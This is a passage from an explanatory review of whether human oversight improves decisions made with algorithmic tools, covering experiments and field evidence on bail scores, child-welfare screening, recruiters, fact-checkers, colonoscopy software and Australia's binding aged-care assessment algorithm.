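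The researchers suspected that the extra figures had distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting the error. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms. The message improved their estimates, and whether they also saw the weights made no significant difference.

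The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, and a nurse who adds up NEWS scores every day may react differently. The visible weights did help the researchers, who knew from the $350,000 weight that extra bathrooms would distort the model's estimate and designed the unusual apartment to exploit this. The Dutch inspectors likewise found OxRec's wrong weight by comparing the code with the published formula. Readable weights seem more useful to someone who has time to test a tool than to someone deciding a case with it.

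Explaining individual outputs has had mixed results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians' accuracy fell from 73% to 61.7% when they received predictions from deliberately biased models. When the models also showed explanations, the clinicians' accuracy was 63.9%, an improvement that could have been due to chance.

### What hundreds of experiments found

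The largest reviews compare people alone, the tool alone, and people using the tool. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. Values of about 0.2 count as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

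On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which the review discusses, shows both patterns with AI tools that were each right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while people naming birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To get from the AI's 73% to 90%, the people naming birds must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, people may struggle to correct risk scores, since simple formulas have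 usually predicted outcomes at least as well as experts.

In a follow-up on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) used AI agents to find studies and extract their results. By October 2026 they had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results also included the AI alone, and in these, people with AI again did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

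In the 2024 review, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its answers, but in the newer review people gained more when it did. That analysis was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from those without in other ways. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

Whether these results count as a success depends on what they are compared with. If a law or ethical rule requires a person to decide, the comparison is with that person working without the tool, and the tool helped on average. If the tool could decide alone, adding a person often made decisions less accurate. But average accuracy counts all errors equally, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may still be worth including to prevent rare, very serious ones.

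### Judges and the Public Safety Assessment

Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when they decide on bail. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risk of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent offence. Judges see a short checklist, but its points come from a fixed model that researchers fitted to past cases. Each jurisdiction adds its own hand-written rules to turn the scores into a recommendation.

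Two randomised trials have tested the PSA's effect on judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined whether the judge received the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. The next table shows how often judges decided as the PSA recommended, calculated from the published counts and percentages.

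| PSA's recommendation | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Cash bail or stricter | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |

In Dane County, judges were more lenient than the PSA and rejected nearly half of its recommendations for bail. In Utah, judges were much harsher than the PSA and rejected most of its recommendations for release. Seeing the PSA raised judges' overall agreement with it by only about six percentage points in each trial, so they did not follow it blindly.

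It is harder to establish whether judges were right when they departed from the PSA, because if a judge sets bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore compared hearings in which the judge saw the PSA with hearings in which the judge did not. Defendants were randomly assigned to the two groups, so both should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released, and any difference in the rate of wrong decisions must come from showing the PSA. They found no significant difference in that rate.

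They could also estimate, within limits, how well the PSA would have done alone. It would have made more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and violent offences, mainly by recommending bail for people who would have caused no trouble. So judges in Dane County had good reason to reject many of its recommendations. An earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated risky.

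A judge may also have a good reason to depart from an accurate score. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts only what happens without an intervention. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk of a new arrest if released without bail. If bail would lower the risk to 10% for one and leave it unchanged for the other, a judge could reasonably treat them differently, but the score gives no basis for doing so.

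Overrides were less successful in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which compared judges' overrides in bail cases with what the algorithm would have achieved. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these overrides were no better than random. When overrides are random, *d* equals *f*. With an 85% accurate tool, overriding a random tenth of its outputs reduces accuracy to 78%. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less strongly to striking details of a case.

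Overrides can also be unfair. Alex Albright found in a 2019 study of bail in Kentucky that judges were more likely to override a low or moderate risk rating for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges using a tool that is equally accurate for both groups could therefore still treat them differently.

### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone calls its child-welfare hotline to report possible neglect or abuse, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, workers have also seen a score from 1 to 20, based on statistical models fitted to earlier cases. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

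Because of a programming fault, the software read some facts as zero and displayed wrong scores. Most errors were small, but some made the software wrongly apply or remove the mandatory label. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using records of 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

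Workers used the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that it would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71% of the cases with that label, although the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. But they often did not follow faulty scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases in which it was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low then received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families, which suggests that the workers had identified families who needed help.

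Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that displayed the mandatory label and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. So they rejected 43% of the false labels but, if false labels were a minority, also nearly a third of the correct ones. That ratio of *d* to *f* is below 2, and workers who overrode a very accurate tool at that ratio would make its results worse. However, a worker could have other reasons not to investigate, such as a recent investigation of the same family. A score also counts as correct here if the software applied the model properly, even if the model was wrong about the family.

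De-Arteaga and colleagues name several likely reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call and could still look up the family's records, which often contained the facts that the software had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived, and it is unclear whether workers hired later would do as well. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had much less to check the software against, with only the recording, its picture and a few basic details such as the patient's age group and sex.

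Workers corrected many individual cases, apparently without discovering the fault they had in common. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have noticed it if the software had shown the facts it used, but that this might also have discouraged them from checking the original records.

### Judging first, or judging independently

One way to keep a tool's output from swaying people's judgement is to have them judge the case before they see the output. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. The third apartment experiment also supports judging first. In the heart-sound experiment, however, judging first did not help overall. In the last block, final accuracy was 52% for participants who judged first and 65% for those who saw the software's answer first. An early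 judgement protects people only if they keep to it, and many participants abandoned correct answers when the software gave a different one.

A more radical design never shows the output to the people who decide. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, have one person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without having seen the AI's advice. When each person is right with probability *h* and all errors are independent, the accuracy of this procedure is

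*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 − *h*)

The terms cover the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the person is right, and only the AI is right. The last two also require the tie-breaker to be right. If people are 75% accurate and the AI is 77% accurate, the procedure is 85% accurate, better than either alone. But with the same people and an AI that is more than 90% accurate, the procedure does worse than the AI alone, so independence does not ensure an improvement on a very good tool.

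Real errors overlap because some cases, such as a blurred image, are hard for everyone. Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, including judgements about skin cancer, colonoscopy images, fake videos and re-arrest. The procedure beat ordinary AI advice in every dataset, by an average of 4.45 percentage points, and helped people who were poor at the task most. The published averages allow a rough comparison of the two methods at the AI's average accuracy of 77%.

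| | Person decides after AI advice | Independent judgements and a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected (*d*) | 45% | 27% |
| Correct AI outputs overturned (*f*) | 18% | 8% |
| Ratio *d*/*f* (3.3 needed) | 2.5 | 3.4 |

The independent procedure catches fewer of the AI's errors but is more accurate overall because it preserves more of the AI's correct answers, which far outnumber its errors. When correct advice contradicted people's first opinion, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas independent tie-breakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. By these rough figures, the procedure does about as well as the AI alone. It would be a poor choice where missing an AI error is much worse than overturning a correct answer.

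It also takes more staff time, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. A hospital could give that role to a senior doctor, but a night ward with one nurse could not use the procedure. Berger and colleagues built their teams by combining judgements that people had already made, so the method still needs a test in which participants know that someone else may overrule them.

People and AI can also divide the work. In an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, described in the 2024 review, an AI classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and left the rest to people. The combination was 84% accurate, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. Such designs were rare in the 2024 review, but in the newer one they were associated with better results.

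### Green's case against relying on the human

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that governments have relied on human oversight without checking whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others say officials must be free to depart from a tool's output, or that human involvement must be meaningful.

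Green criticises policies that require people to oversee algorithms, because most research suggests that people cannot reliably do so. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, since a person is supposedly there to catch the errors. They also let agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff, creating what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The agency would then have to publish this justification, and the public would have to review and approve it before the algorithm could be used. Green argues that an agency should not use an algorithm that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, even with a person in charge. Green objects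 to treating human involvement as proof of safety but does not want to remove people from decisions.

Some evidence supports a less pessimistic view. Allegheny's workers corrected serious errors, judges in Dane County were right to reject many recommendations, and people with AI have generally done better than people without it. Making an agency gather strong evidence before it can use a helpful tool could prolong worse decisions. Green's test would still allow a tool that has been shown to help, so this objection concerns the delay and cost of getting the evidence, both of which could be considerable. The Dane County trial needed years of court records to assess one score in one place, and its findings might not apply in Utah.

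People also do more than correct a tool's predictions. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other roles, such as giving reasons for a decision, respecting a person's dignity and slowing a process that would otherwise move too fast. A judge who reads the hospital's letter about a missed hearing may be valuable to the defendant even if the judge's predictions are no better than the tool's. These roles are a reason to keep a person involved, but they do not show that the person will catch the tool's errors.

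Institutions can fail too. Cabinet approved Robodebt's rule, and officials kept it after lawyers had warned them. Public review of OxRec would have examined its published formula and missed the swapped formulas in the code. Green's proposal would therefore need testing and monitoring both before and after approval. Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers can track outputs across thousands of patients, and so notice a malfunction that a doctor treating one patient could not see. That doctor can still notice what is unusual about the patient, which monitoring averages would miss.

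### Does it matter whether the tool learns?

None of these experiments compared a tool that changes in use with one that does not. Most used models that were fitted to data and then fixed, and the newer review by Vaccaro and colleagues excluded rule-based aids. Their 2024 review separated simpler models from deep neural networks. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, human-AI combinations did much worse with the simpler models (*g* = −0.59) than with the networks (*g* = −0.02). But both kinds of model learned from data, and the tasks probably explain much of the gap, since combinations did relatively well with images and very badly with tables of numbers.

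A likely advantage of a hand-written rule tool is that its users can know what it leaves out. A nurse who knows that NEWS does not account for how long a patient has been breathing fast has a specific reason to override it for someone with chronic lung disease. A short fitted score offers the same advantage if its users can see what it includes. Users of a large model may have to guess whether its output already reflects the fact that worries them. In the apartment experiments, people who could not see the weights seemed to assume that the model would allow for the extra bathrooms.

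Updating a model can also lower the joint accuracy of model and staff, even if the model itself improves, because staff learn from experience where it tends to fail and a refit can move the errors elsewhere. Suppose a model is 85% accurate and staff know that it often misjudges dialysis patients. They correct 60% of its errors and overturn only 5% of its correct outputs, which gives a joint accuracy of 90%. A refit then fixes the dialysis cases and raises the model's own accuracy to 90%, but introduces new errors among younger patients. Staff keep overriding it for dialysis patients and trust it for younger ones. If they now correct 20% of the errors and overturn 10% of the correct outputs, joint accuracy falls to 83%.

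Bansal and colleagues described this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and found that standard training methods do nothing to prevent it. They proposed penalising an updated model for new errors in cases that the old version got right, which gives up some accuracy to keep the model predictable. The same problem can occur when a vendor replaces a frozen model, but this happens less often than a monthly refit, so staff have longer to learn the new version's weaknesses.

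## Does a less accurate tool keep people more attentive?

People tend to check a tool less carefully when it is usually right. Some economists have argued that an organisation may get better decisions from a weaker tool because its staff stay alert. There is little evidence for this. In the best-known experiment, recruiters with a weaker tool spent much longer on each application, but their decisions were barely more accurate than those of recruiters with a stronger tool. The stronger tool alone would have been more accurate than either group. Organisations can also keep people alert without adding errors, for example by planting test cases.

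### A small model of effort

Suppose a person can either accept a tool's output or check it. An error costs the person 1, and a check costs 0.08 in time and effort. Checking catches 60% of the tool's errors. If the tool's accuracy is *a*, a check saves 0.6(1 − *a*) on average, so it is worth the effort only if

0.6(1 − *a*) > 0.08

This holds while accuracy is below about 87%.

| Tool's accuracy | Average saving from a check | Does the person check? | Joint accuracy | Joint accuracy minus the cost of checking |
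|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.15 | Yes | 90% | 0.82 |
| 85% | 0.09 | Yes | 94% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.06 | No | 90% | 0.90 |
| 94% | 0.036 | No | 94% | 0.94 |
| 97% | 0.018 | No | 97% | 0.97 |

Replacing the 85% tool with the 90% one lowers joint accuracy from 94% to 90%, because the person stops checking. But a tool that is more than 94% accurate does better unchecked than the 85% tool does with a person checking it, so a developer who can reach 97% has no reason to stop at 85%.

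The last column also counts the effort of checking, and there the more accurate tool always does better. A nurse who spends less time checking can spend more with patients. By this measure, the 85% tool is better than the 90% tool only if an error does more than twice as much harm in total as it does to the person who checks. That may well be true, since a missed diagnosis hurts the patient far more than the doctor. But the hospital could then make checking easier instead of making the tool less accurate. If the effort of a check were 0.05, the person would keep checking until the tool's accuracy reached about 92%, and the 90% tool would give a joint accuracy of 96%.

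The model assumes that people know how accurate the tool is, check either every case or none, and catch the same share of errors with any tool, although a better tool's remaining errors may be harder to spot. Its most important simplification is that people never overturn a correct output. If they overturned 5% of correct outputs while checking, joint accuracy with the 85% tool would be 89.75%, slightly below the unchecked 90% tool. A person who knew this would not check the 85% tool either.

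### When a weaker AI pays in theory

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, worked out when an organisation would prefer a weaker AI. In their model, an organisation chooses a project. One project is best for the organisation and another is best for its employee, but choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. With probability *E*, the AI discovers what the projects are worth and picks the organisation's favourite. The employee discovers their worth with probability *e*, and a higher *e* takes more effort. If the employee's favourite goes ahead, the organisation gets a fraction α of what it would have got from its own favourite.

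When the AI has the final say, the organisation can expect this share of the best result:

*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α

The employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so a better AI gives the employee less reason to try. In the paper's simplest example, *e* equals 1 − *E*. If both sides also want the same project (α = 1), the formula becomes *E* + (1 − *E*)². The organisation gets 100% of the best result with no AI, 75% with an AI that succeeds half the time, and 91% with one that succeeds 90% of the time. Improving the AI lowers the organisation's result until *E* reaches 50%, and any imperfect AI is worse than none.

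The example strongly favours a weak AI because the employee in it always finds the best project without one, which few real experts could do. In the general model, a weaker AI can be the better choice only if the employee's interests are close to the organisation's and the employee's effort falls sharply as the AI improves. If a lorry driver mostly uses any freedom to visit a friend on the way, the employer loses little when the driver stops thinking about routes.

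Athey and colleagues also consider giving the employee the final say. The organisation might then benefit from an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations are particularly bad for the employee, because the employee would work harder to avoid having to rely on them. The paper has no data, so it shows only that such cases are possible.

### An experiment with recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 résumés for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey of adult skills that had also tested each person's maths, so Dell'Acqua could tell which decisions were right.

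Each recruiter was randomly assigned to work without AI or with a tool that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The instructions included the tool's accuracy. Recruiters practised on the first 12 résumés and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results cover the other 32 résumés and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In the table, the figure for each group with a tool is the average for recruiters without AI plus that group's estimated difference.

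| Tool | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Score out of 10, counting confidence | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The weaker tool clearly made recruiters take more time, but its effect on their decisions is much less certain. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). The gap between the groups on the ten-point score, which also reflects how confident recruiters were in each decision, was borderline statistically significant (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The extra attention also faded. Recruiters with the weaker tool spent 12.5 seconds longer per résumé than those without AI on the first 16 résumés, but only 7.8 seconds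 longer on the last 16. Nobody knows whether any of the extra attention would last through a month of daily use.

More experienced recruiters seemed to gain more from the weaker tool. It raised their share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the less experienced. With the perfect tool the pattern reversed, because experienced recruiters were more likely to go against advice that was always right.

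In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) objects that the 85% tool alone would have beaten both groups by about ten percentage points, and that the recruiters "aren't asleep enough". The figures support this objection. Recruiters with the 85% tool rejected about 26% of its recommendations, although only about 15% were wrong. They were less accurate than the tool alone because they overruled it too often, not because they followed it blindly. An employer that has to keep a person in charge cannot use the tool alone, but it would still gain little by choosing the weaker tool.

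Collins also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. They said that the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have changed the recruiters' behaviour more than the numbers did. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

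Popular accounts have overstated the result. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, says that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Recruiters with the high-quality AI did slightly better than those without AI, though this difference too could be due to chance. The study has not appeared in a journal. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2026 article that Dell'Acqua co-wrote, still lists it as a working paper.

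### Showing or withholding predictions

An organisation could keep an accurate tool and hide some of its predictions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with online participants who judged whether factual statements were true. The August 2026 version of the working paper reports two experiments. Both used GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities.

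In the first experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability that the statement was true. From their answers, the researchers estimated a curve *V*(*x*), the chance that a person decides correctly when that probability is *x*. The curve's shape shows whether hiding predictions can help. Hiding them merges different cases, so people know only their average probability. If the curve is convex, meaning it bends upwards like a U, people do better when they see each probability.

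The curve was roughly convex. When the researchers sorted the statements into three groups, with average probabilities of 24%, 57% and 81%, the curve predicted that people who saw these averages would be right 73%, 64% and 79% of the time. It predicted 67% accuracy for people who knew only that 65% of all statements were true. People made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated certain to be true than on one it gave a 50% chance. A much larger drop in effort could have lowered the ends of the curve and made hiding predictions worthwhile.

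The second experiment tested five policies on a new group of people.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without seeing the AI's predictions | 68.9% |
| People decide and see every prediction | 72.3% |
| People decide and see one of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its predictions | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its predictions | 74.9% |

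Seeing the predictions slightly reduced people's effort. They spent 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48 and used outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%. But their accuracy rose by about 3.5 percentage points, so hiding all the predictions to preserve effort would have made them less accurate. Hiding only the uncertain predictions made no significant difference, because those predictions gave people little information.

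The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, slightly more often than people who saw its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of people's errors in combining those predictions with their own judgement to overconfidence in that judgement, which a less accurate tool would not have corrected. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true. Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's tendency to give the AI too little weight would have added only 0.1.

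People can improve less on a more accurate AI. Using the same curve, the researchers estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web search. On its own, the model was right 86.4% of the time. Letting people decide the 13.9% of statements where they were likely to do better than the model would raise accuracy only to 86.7%, and having them decide every statement with the model's help would lower it to 83.0%. The estimate assumes that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model produces it.

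The participants were laypeople judging politically neutral statements, and professionals may react differently. Agarwal and colleagues cite their earlier work with radiologists, in which withholding the AI's prediction improved accuracy in some cases. Those radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight but were not overconfident.

### Accuracy where people rely on it

A tool that is less accurate overall can also be more useful if its errors fall where people will catch them. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a person accepts a tool's confident answers and solves the cases where it is unsure. Under this assumption, the tool's accuracy on the unsure cases does not affect the final decisions.

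Suppose accepting the tool's answer is worth 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. A person who solves the case instead is always right, but the effort reduces the value to 0.5. In this model, the person should accept the tool's answer only if its confidence is at least 75%. The following invented tools each handle 100 cases.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers, all right | 60 | 70 |
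| Unsure answers | 40, of which 28 right | 30, of which 15 right |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 88% | 85% |
| Value with a person | 60 + 20 = 80 | 70 + 15 = 85 |

Tool B is less accurate but more valuable because the person has to solve fewer cases, not because it keeps anyone alert. If anything, it lets the person safely pay attention to fewer cases.

Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise this kind of value instead of accuracy. On artificial data designed to show the effect, a simple model's accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points, but its value to the team rose from 0.593 to 0.654 per case. They also tested two kinds of model on each of four real datasets about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The expected value, calculated from the models' own probabilities, rose in six of the eight comparisons, but the value of the actual decisions fell in all eight. No people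 took part, so the study cannot show how real users would behave.

Clear confidence signals may help more than lower accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) had 110 people watch animations of coloured dots and say which colour was most common. Participants answered once, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own answer. The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, measured as an AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

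| AI's accuracy | How well its confidence separates right from wrong | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Arithmetic explains the pattern. If people knew exactly when the 66%-accurate AI was right, they could follow it in those 66 cases out of 100 and judge the other 34 themselves. With their own accuracy at 55%, they would get about 19 of those right, for a total of 85%. If the AI's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, they could do no better than follow it every time and get 66%.

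An AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than one that was right 66% of the time but had less reliable confidence scores. The lower accuracy didn't itself help, since a 66% AI with equally good confidence scores gave the same result. Real systems' scores rarely separate right answers from wrong ones this well, and the participants learned the correct answer after every trial. Even so, a developer who wants people to check the cases that need checking would do better to improve the confidence scores than to add errors.

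### When the tool fails or is taken away

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when it failed. These losses were most likely when the automation selected actions rather than only analysing information.

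This finding is about how much of the work a machine does, not how often it is right. If a developer makes a tool less accurate, it still recommends an action but fails more often. The experiments therefore give a better reason to limit a tool's role than to limit its accuracy. Even a severe loss of performance during failures can be worth accepting if failures are rare enough. A more automated system that fails half as often does more total harm through failures only if each failure is more than twice as harmful.

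People may also lose skill over months of using a tool. The main direct evidence, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of software that marks possible growths during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

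That is a large drop, and adjusting for other factors did not remove it. But the study was not randomised, and the two periods may have differed in the season or in which patients had an examination without AI. The doctors were also still using the software for other patients, so they may have temporarily changed how they looked at the screen without losing any skill.

A separate Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors stop using the software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

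| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance differed significantly between the periods before and after it used the software. This suggests that any loss of skill is temporary, but the study cannot rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, the margin of error still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, and the others may have improved through practice. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after doctors began using such software.

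None of these studies compared tools of different accuracy, so they do not show that a less accurate tool would preserve skill. Such a tool might even do more damage if doctors relied on it just as much.

### Accepting errors to keep people alert

Even if a weaker tool led to better decisions overall, it would harm some people whom a better tool would have spared. In the effort model, suppose that the 90% tool makes ten errors in 100 cases, and the 85% tool makes the same ten and five more. Switching to the weaker tool and checking it corrects six of the original ten errors and three of the five additional ones. Six patients are better off, but two suffer errors they would have avoided if the hospital had not deliberately chosen the weaker tool.

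A hospital could defend this by pointing out that total errors fall from ten to six. Hospitals already accept similar trade-offs, for instance when they set an alert threshold that will miss some patients. Unlike setting a threshold, though, making a tool worse is avoidable. The two patients could fairly ask why the hospital did not use the better tool and find another way to make staff check it. The hospital would have a good answer only if it had tried other methods and had strong evidence that the weaker tool reduced harm. One unpublished experiment with a difference of one percentage point is far too weak to support that conclusion.

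The hospital could instead keep the 90% tool and tell staff that it is 85% accurate. In the model, staff would then check its answers and reach 96% accuracy. Dell'Acqua's theory also implies that underestimating a tool improves decisions, but only because it assumes that a check always gives the right answer. But the hospital would be deceiving its staff, who might discover the tool's real accuracy from experience and then distrust what the hospital told them about other tools.

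This objection applies to making a tool less accurate so that its errors keep people attentive, but not to choosing a slightly less accurate tool for another benefit, such as being easier to check.

### Test cases, rotation and selective display

Test cases can give staff a reason to check without exposing patients to extra errors. Airport security already uses them in X-ray screening, where software inserts pictures of weapons into images of real bags and shows the screener whether they spotted the weapon. In the effort model, a hospital could add four cases with a deliberately wrong output to every 100 real ones. With the 90% tool, 14 of 104 outputs (13.5%) would then be wrong, just enough to make checking worthwhile. Joint accuracy on the real cases would be 96%, compared with 94% with the weaker tool.

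Planting errors works only if staff care as much about catching a planted error as a real one, so they need prompt feedback and some credit when they succeed. Staff should know that the hospital uses test cases, but not which cases they are. The method suits scans and written files better than a ward, where a nurse could waste time on an invented patient. The hospital must also remove every test case before anyone acts on it.

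Rotation means that people regularly work without the tool, which gives them practice but takes away the tool's help. If the fact-checkers had judged one statement in ten without predictions, for example, their average accuracy would have fallen by about 0.3 percentage points. It is unclear how long these periods need to be. The Polish doctors were already doing some colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate in those examinations fell anyway. The Norwegian doctors worked without AI for a longer block and showed no clear loss, but neither study tested rotation as a remedy.

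Selective display is easy to try, because the software only has to hide certain predictions. In the fact-checking experiment, hiding the uncertain ones did almost no harm, but it didn't improve accuracy either. Hiding confident predictions would be riskier, because those help people most. A hospital could reasonably start by showing a tool's confidence clearly and planting test cases where this is safe, then add periods without the tool if unaided performance starts to fall. To notice such a fall, it has to measure how well its staff perform before they start using the tool.

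## Does confining a system to simple or advisory tasks leave the decision with people?

Alert staff can correct a tool's mistakes only if their organisation lets them. In Australia, the assessors who visit older people to work out how much home care they need have mostly not been allowed to do this since November 2025. Their software does little more than score a questionnaire, but the law makes its result binding.

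Limiting what a system can do does not limit the authority an institution gives it, or vice versa. An advisory role limits a system's authority on paper, but people keep the decision in practice only if they also have the time, information and freedom to disagree.

| Tool | What it can do | What its output does |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS | Adds up points for seven observations | Prompts staff, who can call for help at any score |
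| Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool | Sorts people into funding levels from recorded answers | Sets the funding level |
| GPT-4 in the diagnosis trial | Discusses almost any written case | Nothing, unless the doctor uses it |

### A binding score in Australian aged care

Support at Home is a government programme that funds services for older people living at home. It has eight levels of ongoing support, each with a quarterly budget, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026). An assessor interviews the person and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm converts the answers into a level, and another sets the person's priority. An official called an assessment delegate then approves the result.

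Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law show that, since 1 November 2025, assessors have been allowed to depart from the algorithm's result only to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care. They may not move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department's lawyers based this on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which prescribes the criteria for each level and allows no others. The software still has an override button that prompts assessors for a reason, but the department monitors its use and raises improper overrides with the organisations it pays to carry out assessments.

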